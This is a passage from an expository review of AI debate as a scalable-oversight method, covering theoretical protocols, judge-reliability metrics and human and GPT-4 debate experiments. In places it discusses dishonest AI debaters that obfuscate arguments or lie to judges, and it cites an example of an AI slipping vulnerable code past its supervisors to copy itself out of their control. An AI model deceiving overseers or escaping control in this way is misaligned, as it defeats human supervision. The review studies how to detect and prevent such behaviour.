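The arguments about physics had no such giveaway. The researchers constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and the honest arguments were also long. Two honest arguments already had about 30 claims each when only partly written out, and the debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect. So a long argument can require a very accurate judge even when each step is simple.

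These experiments show that the problem arises in ordinary argument as well as in cryptography. They don't show how common it is, and nobody had systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. An honest debater might also know from long experience that an argument is suspicious but be unable to justify that suspicion to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to be right unless it contains many errors. Suppose an argument of 1,024 steps fails only if at least a tenth of them are wrong. When such an argument fails, a challenge to a random step finds an error at least one time in ten, and 22 independent challenges find at least one error about 90% of the time or more. Later theoretical work has mostly built on one of these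 two conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to require that every part of an argument be spelled out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a computation of $T$ steps, some of which call for a human judgement, such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the dispute about the sum, Alice would write out all 1,023 additions with their running totals, and the judge would do one addition instead of ten.

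The debate is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge makes a constant number of human judgements, however large $T$ is. The honest debater needs on the order of $T\log T$ steps, not much more than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This improves on the 2018 theorem, where the honest debater might also have needed unlimited computing power.

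Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. She can't just assert that a number has no factor between two huge values, because nobody could check that as a single step. Bob can go through the whole argument and find the first step that doesn't hold.

But the complete argument may be very long. An AI system could reach an answer quickly using patterns it learned in training, while an argument that a person could check might take billions of steps. For software, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the program works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover only problems for which people could have checked the full argument after extremely extensive reflection. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which they acknowledge may overestimate AI systems.

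These protocols need two debaters because some results about a single powerful prover fail when the computation depends on judgements whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Making two provers compete avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient protocols with only one prover for such computations, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

#### When human judges disagree

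Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges who don't always give the same answer. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan is to exclude studies with clear flaws. For each study, Alice states how likely a human rater is to call it flawed. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge asks many raters about that study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

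This version also prevents a trick that Irving and colleagues had worried about. In a computation that involves chance, Alice could choose a slightly lucky result at every step and arrive at an outcome that would almost never happen by chance. Each debater therefore supplies a random number between 0 and 1 at every step. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so neither debater can control the result.

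Small errors can still build up over a long argument. To limit this, the theorem requires the computation to be $K$-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K\delta$. Under this condition, if the honest debater follows the protocol, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate improves these odds. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates, each right with probability 3/5, would be right about 98% of the time.

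The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so the method saves work only if $K$ is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$. Even then, a constant number of judgements can be large. The written protocol uses $192d^2\log 100$ samples to check a disputed step, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. With $K=1$ and natural logarithms, this comes to about 20 million judgements of one question. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer samples, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a small number of judgements would be enough.

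Random disagreement also differs from error. If 90% of raters share a misconception about what makes a study flawed, 90% is the correct figure in this model, and Alice wins by predicting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The other condition, robustness, leads to a protocol in which Bob never has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob states how likely different combinations of true and false subclaims are. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it into smaller subclaims. They continue until the judge can check what remains.

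In each round, the protocol draws a set of true-or-false answers at random from Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims, and works out whether these answers would make the claim above them true. Bob's earlier probability for that claim should match. If he gave the claim a probability of 0.7 and Alice said this was too low, she gains 0.3 when the claim comes out true and loses 0.7 when it comes out false. If his new probabilities make the claim true 70% of the time, her average gain is

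$$0.7\times 0.3-0.3\times 0.7=0.$$

If they make it true 90% of the time, she gains 0.2 on average, which is the size of his inconsistency. The protocol also multiplies the stakes by a fixed factor each round. In the final round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

In the example of Alice's 1,024 claims, Bob knows that $F$ is false but not whether the error is in her claim that $G$ is true or in her claim that $G$ implies $F$. He can now say that one of the two is false and that each has a 50% chance of being the false one. Whichever Alice picks, he gives each of the two claims beneath it a 25% chance of being false, and he keeps halving the probability each round. His probabilities are consistent in every round. By the tenth, he gives the last claim a 1/1,024 chance of being false, so if the judge finds it true, he was off by only 1/1,024. Alice could do better only if she knew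 where her own flaw was.

The same change makes an honest Alice's task harder. Bob no longer has to name a flaw, so he can express a little doubt about each of her subclaims. If her conclusion depends on all of them, these small doubts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's breakdown of the problem to be stable. A breakdown is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

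The paper gives the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds do. The majority disappears if a quarter of the supportive studies, or a sixth of all studies, turn out to be flawed. If these are chosen at random from the supportive studies, each one is overturned with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. A proof that needs all of its $q$ steps is much less stable. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a $1/q$ chance of being the wrong one, but the proof always fails, so $\rho$ is $q$.

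#### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the breakdown has depth $d$. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her breakdown is stable, she can earn an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. If she gives the right answer only a fraction $a$ of the time, some Bob can hold her average payoff to

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as Bob does more computation. An Alice who is right half the time can therefore earn only about half as much as an honest one. Training that rewards her for her payoff should push her towards correct answers, and developers could tell from her average payoff whether it had worked.

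The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even when her breakdown is unstable. If an honest Alice can find only unstable breakdowns, the protocol rejects her argument even though it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, but it may exclude many useful arguments. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

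The gain over random challenges depends on $\rho$ being much smaller than $q$. With ten subclaims in each of three rounds, a random challenge finds a single flaw once in 1,000 debates. If $\rho$ is 2, training needs on the order of $2^3=8$ debates to get a useful signal. But in the disputed sum, each total depends on both halves, so $\rho$ and $q$ are both 2. With ten halvings, both methods need on the order of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ debates, so the protocol has no advantage.

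Giving Bob an easier job also has a drawback, because the bound on the size of his computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so $q$ has to stay small. The theorem proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him using the true answers to the questions, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find him some other way.

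The paper's original 2025 version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who joined as authors found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision, which defines stability in terms of each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Even the corrected result shows only that the payoffs favour an Alice who is usually right. It doesn't guarantee that the judge will identify the right side in a particular debate. The result is therefore much more useful for training, where the payoffs matter over many debates, than for a principal who needs to make one decision.

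The judge has to rule correctly on a single small claim at the end of the debate. The theorem assumes that these rulings contain no errors, but the definition of stability suggests how errors would grow if they did. The probability of error can increase by a factor of up to $\rho$ at each level of the argument. If each answer at the bottom has a 1% chance of being wrong and $\rho=2$, the chance of error at the top can reach 8% with three levels. With ten levels, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it is no longer informative. A less accurate judge therefore needs shorter or more robust arguments.

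### Counting the bits a judge must read

A judge may be able to check one step but still have to read a long transcript to find it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge must read by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge has to inspect to decide correctly when the honest debater plays well. The count includes bits of both the original input and the transcript, but not anything the debaters write that the judge never reads.

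Any computation on bits is equivalent to a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has 1,024 gates, the judge needs ten bits to read which gate Bob means, one for Alice's value at that gate, and two for the gate's inputs. The total is 13, and for a circuit of $s$ gates it is

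$$\log_2 s+3.$$

The judge can use the same method on its own reasoning. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads everything and then applies some procedure to decide who won. That procedure is also a computation, so Alice can write out every step the judge would have taken, and Bob can point to a mistake. The judge then checks one gate of the computation instead of carrying it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading only on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. They also prove the converse for a slightly larger class, PSPACE/poly, in which the judge also receives some fixed advice for each input length.

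This is close to the least a judge could read. If a judge inspects $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those it has already read, there are fewer than $2^\ell$ bits it could ever inspect. So if the answer may depend on any of $n$ bits, $\ell$ must be at least about $\log_2 n$, which is ten for 1,024 bits. Letting the judge choose at random where to look lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

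The paper's conclusion says that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That is too optimistic as a general figure. By the formula above, the judge needs 23 queries for a procedure of a million gates and 43 for one of a trillion. The number of queries still grows very slowly with the size of the circuit, so the paper's main point stands.

The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice may need enormous computing power to argue well, and Bob may need it to find her mistake, so limiting how much the judge has to read does not protect against obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic limit holds when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

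The judge in this model needs very little competence, but it has to be reliable. If it misreads each of 13 bits with probability 1%, it gets all of them right only about 88% of the time, and one wrong bit in the address sends it to the wrong gate. Reading each bit five times and taking the majority would reduce the chance of getting any of the 13 wrong to about one in 8,000, if the mistakes are independent. Repeated readings are easy when the bits are entries in a table. Whether a study has a clear flaw is also a one-bit question, but a person may have to read the whole study to answer it, and asking the same person five times is unlikely to produce five independent answers.

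## How is a judge's reliability measured?

Theorists can calculate how a judge's mistakes add up over a debate, but finding out how often a real judge makes them requires experiments. These experiments differ so much in setup and scoring that the same judge could look good in one and useless in another.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design that she called sandwiching, because the model is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model trained on large amounts of both valid and debunked medical research. Doctors would then assess the advice.

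*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how a research programme could use this design. The non-experts adjust their approach until they are convinced it works, and the experts then tell them whether they were right. The researchers hope that after enough rounds they will have a method that works the first time, without the experts. They would need such a method for a model that is better than every expert. Debate is one method they could test this way.

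Their own experiment tested ordinary conversation with a chat model. To simplify the setup, they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they used an answer key instead of the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story.

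| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each but left out each task's top scorer, who scored so high alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that the model was no longer more capable. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which someone relying on a more capable model could not get.

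People working with the model scored higher than either the model or people working alone, but on MMLU this may not be evidence of good judgement. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others, scoring 55% alone. If the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, combining the two gives $0.4 + 0.6\times 0.65 = 79\%$, even though the person never spots a mistake by the model. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

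In support of this explanation, Recchia and colleagues found that participants were less likely to answer MMLU questions correctly when their conversation went beyond one turn. This evidence isn't conclusive, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. Still, the table alone doesn't show that participants could judge the model's answers.

### Choices that affect the result

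Experimenters have to decide what the debaters will have that the judge lacks. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created an information gap by letting the debaters read a story the judge could not see, so a debater could help much as a good search tool might. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested capability gaps, where any improvement in the judge's accuracy had to come from the debaters' knowledge or reasoning. They tested one set of very difficult questions both with and without an article that only the debaters could read.

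Experimenters also choose whether to assign debaters their sides. Assigning sides produces as many arguments for wrong answers as for right ones, so experimenters can see how the judge handles both. But it requires models to lie well on request. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters were trained partly to be honest, which may have handicapped the side arguing for the wrong answer.

Letting models choose what to argue is closer to how people would use them. In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model would give on its own, and the other has to oppose it. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could also agree.

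Debaters can also speak simultaneously or in turn. When they take turns, the second speaker can answer the first one's final argument without facing a reply. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats, but their debaters had no training that might have taught them to exploit the last word. The order in which the judge sees the answers can also affect its score, because models often favour the answer in a particular position. A judge who picks the first answer 60% of the time, without reading anything, scores 60% if the right answer always comes first and 50% if the order is random.

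Finally, experimenters can ask what the judge believes before the exchange. Recchia and colleagues had participants give probabilities for the possible answers both before and after talking to the model. A judge who is right 70% of the time after a debate may have started at 50% or at 90%, and only the earlier answers show whether the debate helped. They also show which verdicts changed. If a debate corrects 20 wrong answers in every hundred but makes 15 right ones wrong, it has changed 35 verdicts while raising accuracy by only five points. Asking first may itself affect the result. Bowman and colleagues cite a study in which people working with an AI system did worse if they saw its answer before attempting the problem themselves.

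### What should debate have to beat?

Any useful form of debate should beat direct answering, but this is easy when the judge lacks a text it needs. For such questions, Kenton and colleagues also tested judges that could read the text, which is a much harder baseline to beat.

Consultancy seems fairer, because the judge at least hears from an AI system that has seen the evidence. But experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge believes a consultant 80% of the time when it argues for the right answer and 60% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. With assigned sides, the judge's accuracy is

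$$0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0.4 = 60\%.$$

In open consultancy, if the consultant chooses the right answer 90% of the time and is no more or less convincing than before, the same judge scores

$$0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.4 = 76\%.$$

A judge who always deferred to this consultant would be right 90% of the time. If the judge scored 75% with debate, debate would seem far better than consultancy, about as good as open consultancy, and much worse than deferring to the consultant.

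The main objection to consultancy as a baseline is that it is too easy to beat. In half the cases, the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer, while a debate always includes an argument for the right one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) say in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that if debate beats consultancy, this shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

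*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which side to argue and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the judge finds the best argument for the truth even slightly more convincing than the best argument for the falsehood, a consultant that knows this will always argue for the truth. Roger describes a case in which the judge's reactions are so noisy that a debate does little better than a coin flip. A consultant that can't predict the noise still does best by choosing the true side every time, because that side is more convincing on average. Roger admits that this example rests on unrealistic assumptions, including that an argument is as convincing next to the opposing argument as it is alone.

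A commenter on Roger's post disputed this last assumption with the example of whether $\sqrt{3}$ is rational. A judge might accept a plausible argument for either answer if it were the only one presented. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two arguments, and comparing them could expose the flaw. If so, a debater would have a reason to prefer the truth, but a consultant might not.

Another commenter, who had worked on earlier experiments, defended assigning sides at random. If the model is already right 90% of the time, deferring to it works so well that what a method of supervision adds is hard to see. Starting from even odds makes any added information easier to detect. That is a good reason to use consultancy when studying how much a judge learns from an exchange, but anyone deciding whether to use debate at all also needs to know whether it beats the simpler alternatives.

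Recchia and colleagues used deference, meaning always accepting the model's answer, as an explicit baseline. They chose questions on which the model was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always deferred would score 75%. They told participants that the model was correct most of the time, but not always. They report that even open consultancy without Roger's training is hard to beat reliably. But deference gives no protection when the model is wrong, so a method with lower overall accuracy could still be worth having if it caught many of the model's errors.

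### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose two judges each approve or reject the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The first judge approves all of them. The second rejects 12 of the wrong answers but also 12 of the right ones, so it approves 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 80% for both. But about 11% of the answers the second judge approves are wrong (8 of 76), compared with 20% for the first.

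Other measures separate the two judges:

| | Approves everything | Rejects 12 wrong and 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.42 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on right answers and on wrong answers. The second judge approves 85% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 72.5%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for AI judges because a judge can get high accuracy by always giving the more common verdict. If $d$ is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and $e$ is the share of right answers it rejects, balanced accuracy is $(1+d-e)/2$. The same formula applies to the judge with even priors who sometimes rejects true claims.

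To calculate macro-F1, let $TP$ be the right answers the judge approves, $TN$ the wrong answers it rejects, $FP$ the wrong answers it approves and $FN$ the right answers it rejects. The F1 score for right answers is

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

and the score for wrong answers has $TN$ in place of $TP$. These scores are 0.87 and 0.55 for the second judge, and macro-F1 is their average. Elasky and colleagues used it because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposed answer, and plain accuracy can reward that. But macro-F1 has no fixed score for guessing. In this example, a judge who approves everything gets 0.44 and one who approves 80 answers at random gets about 0.50, though neither can tell right from wrong. Small differences may therefore reflect how often a judge says yes.

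The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth, from $-1$ (always wrong) to 1 (always right):

$$\frac{TP\times TN-FP\times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

For the second judge, this is

$$\frac{68\times 12-8\times 12}{\sqrt{76\times 80\times 20\times 24}}\approx 0.42.$$

A judge who approves everything scores 0 by convention, because the numerator and denominator of the formula are both zero. Random guessing also scores 0 on average.

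The coefficient still depends on the share of answers that are right. If 98% of them were right, a judge with the same success rates of 85% and 60% would score only about 0.17, because most of the answers it rejected would be right. Its balanced accuracy would still be 72.5%. So researchers can't compare coefficients from two experiments without knowing the share of right answers in each. Results are also less certain when there are fewer questions. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

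#### Confidence

Judges can also give probabilities. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. Bowman and colleagues sorted answers into five levels of confidence and averaged the differences between confidence and accuracy at each level. If people were right 39% of the time when they said 42%, the error at that level was three points.

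With the model's help, participants' calibration error fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU, where average confidence went from 54% to 80% but accuracy only from 57% to 75%. When the researchers combined the participants' answers to MMLU questions, 84 of the combined answers had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right.

However, a judge can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example with 100 answers, a judge would be perfectly calibrated if it simply gave every answer an 80% chance of being right.

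#### Share of the gap recovered

Another measure compares the judge's improvement with the improvement that was possible. The share of the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with help}-\text{accuracy alone}}{\text{best achievable accuracy}-\text{accuracy alone}}.$$

On QuALITY, people scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, while experts scored 93.5%. Using the model therefore closed $28.2/44.9$, or about 63%, of the gap between people alone and experts. If the upper limit is instead the model's best score alone, 66.9%, the share is 154%, so the share means little unless the researchers say which upper limit they used. It is also unstable when the gap is small. If a judge scores 88% alone and could reach at most 90%, one extra correct answer in 100 closes half the gap.

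### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

All these measures concern the judge's verdicts, but a developer training a debater also needs to know what behaviour those verdicts reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small test on grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose the right answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore achieve high accuracy without any supervision, but training on its verdicts would reward a lie as much as the truth.

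They propose the agent score difference instead. The experimenters run the protocol twice on the same question. In one run, the AI system argues for the right answer and the judge gives that answer a probability $p_\top$. In the other, it argues for the wrong answer, to which the judge gives a probability $p_\bot$. The score is

$$\log p_\top-\log p_\bot.$$

For the judge who believes the truth with probability 0.8 and the lie with probability 0.6, this is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from different runs. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1 and so gets an OpenTrust score of 0.

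A small positive score can be enough if training is effective. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model a system that chooses the true side with probability

$$\frac{e^{s/\beta}}{1+e^{s/\beta}},$$

where $s$ is the score difference and a smaller $\beta$ means that the system responds more strongly to reward. With $s=0.29$, it chooses the truth 57% of the time if $\beta=1$ and about 95% of the time if $\beta=0.1$. In the limit, it always tells the truth, although the judge still believes 60% of the lies it hears.

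In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so $p_\bot = 1-p_\top$ and the score difference is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy. The two measures are not equivalent for consultancy, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think earlier experiments were wrong to compare debate with consultancy on accuracy. Their score difference also makes direct answering a meaningful baseline, because it treats direct answering as a reward for telling the judge what the judge already believes.

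The researchers tested the benchmark on 100 maths problems with models from 2024, using a version of the score that runs from $-2$ to 2 and avoids infinite values. Debate scored about 1.4, direct answering 1.2 and consultancy 0.3 to 0.4. A single argument with no questions scored 1.2, so they conclude that questioning a consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants had different instructions from the systems that gave a single argument, which may explain some of the difference.

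If a model lies badly when told to, $p_\bot$ will be too low and the protocol will look better than it is.

### Averages and the worst case

An average score can also hide a small group of questions on which lying earns a higher reward. Suppose the score difference is $0.5$ on 95 questions and $-0.5$ on the other five. The average is 0.45, which looks good, but a system that always chose the side with the higher reward would lie on all five, and training would reinforce those lies.

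Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of an AI system that gets one piece of vulnerable code past its supervisors and uses it to copy itself out of their control. They suggest looking at the lowest scores a protocol produces, but leave this to future work. A sample of questions may not contain the worst cases. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen questions, its true error rate could still be about 3%, or 300 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. That estimate applies only to questions and arguments like those in the test, and a debater trained to win will look for others.

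## Does debate help a judge who lacks the facts?

Most early experiments with written arguments tested an information gap between the debaters and the judge. The debaters had read a short story that the judge had not, and they debated a question about its plot. This design lets researchers make anyone an expert or a non-expert by choosing who reads the story.

### The stories

The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) asked 22 writers to read whole texts, mostly science fiction stories, and write multiple-choice questions about them. The texts take 20 to 45 minutes to read, according to *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this research.

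Two groups of people then tried each question. The first group read the text without a time limit, and Pang and colleagues dropped any question that most of this group found ambiguous or unanswerable. The second group had 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. Questions that most of the second group got wrong went into the hard subset, which contains about half of the 6,737 questions. When new readers with unlimited time answered a sample of hard questions, their majority vote was correct on 89.1% of them.

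Answering these questions takes more than a keyword search but seldom requires the whole story. Readers judged that 81% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, and only 26% needed a third of the text or more. A debater who knows the story can therefore often find a few passages that largely settle the question. For debates, researchers usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

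### Two experiments that found no gain

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges could see the story, but only for 90 seconds. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotations. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a right answer and 50 cents for each judge persuaded of a wrong one.

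The 194 judges, recruited online, had either the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both sides' quotations and arguments. The accuracies below are grouped by how the researchers chose the wrong answer.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
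| Careful readers called it the best wrong option | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations helped in every row, but accuracy was slightly lower in every row when judges also had the arguments. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the lower accuracy. Judges with arguments typically submitted an answer after 57 seconds, and in a pilot, giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made little difference. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges were also somewhat more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

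In the earlier experiment, the two sides never replied to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. With the opening arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, and the counter-arguments changed these figures by less than a percentage point. None of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without arguments.

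Bad writing is not an obvious explanation either. Members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments, and each type averaged more than 7 out of 10, with the honest side slightly ahead. They also noticed that on questions of fact, the honest writer could point to a passage, while the dishonest one had to lie or quote out of context. The two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story.

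### Debating a story the judge never sees

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges had no access to the story beyond the debaters' quotations. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and request evidence, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

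If $p$ is the judge's final probability for the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the judge's score was

$$\log_2 p-0.05t.$$

A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores $-1$. Saying 90% scores about $-0.15$ if that answer is right and $-3.3$ if it is wrong, so exaggerating one's confidence lowers the expected score. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the consultant argued for an assigned answer and had twice the space. They repeated both formats with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, making the arguments. All the judges were human.

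| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Characters quoted per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read the story could reach about 92.5% accuracy. Human debate therefore closed about 80% of the gap between guessing and reading, while revealing only 3.5% of the average story.

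GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted little, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was even worse at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 consultancy probably did well because the model could not lie convincingly, and a supervisor should not count on that.

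The contrast between people and GPT-4 is less certain than the table suggests. Human debate's ten-point lead over human consultancy has a margin of error of about ten points. For GPT-4 the margin is about 12 points, so the experiment could have missed a benefit as large as the one it found with people. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, after the mix of participants had changed. The human result was still barely statistically significant after they adjusted for who was judging. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and other later work with better AI debaters also found that debate beat consultancy when the judge couldn't see the story.

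### The judges' mistakes

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer, about two dozen in each format, and labelled each mistake with one or more causes.

In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held. A third of the mistaken debates ended too early, either after one round or immediately after the judge's preference changed, so nobody could reply. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round in such cases.

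In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes involved a judge who never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge had never read the story and had to guess what to ask about, whereas the opponent in a debate knows what to ask.

Michael and colleagues hope that more skilled honest debaters will make fewer mistakes. But this kind of analysis can't easily reveal the dishonest side's mistakes. A reader who knows the story can see which passage an honest debater should have quoted, but to find a lie that would have worked better, the reader has to invent it and guess whether the judge would have believed it. The researchers acknowledge that the judges' accuracy may be high partly because dishonest debaters missed their best strategy.

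Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. In human consultancies, they chose the right answer in three cases out of four, but their confident mistakes pulled their average score down to $-1.24$, worse than if they had said 50% and stopped at once. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the score by at most about 0.2.

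### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues point to three differences from the earlier experiments. Their debates could always go on for another round, their judges could ask questions, and their judges never saw the story.

Later results make length a less likely explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI judges did best after one or two rounds. But these experiments used debates of fixed length, so they don't test whether debaters lie less when they may always face another reply.

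The judge's questions don't seem to matter much either. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports the same accuracy for human judges whether or not they could question the debaters, which surprised its authors.

Hiding the whole story from the judges probably matters more. Parrish's judges could look for the answer themselves and were right about two-thirds of the time from the story alone. Michael's judges had to learn from the debaters or guess. They started with almost no idea of the answer, and in 91% of debates their initial probability was between 45% and 55%.

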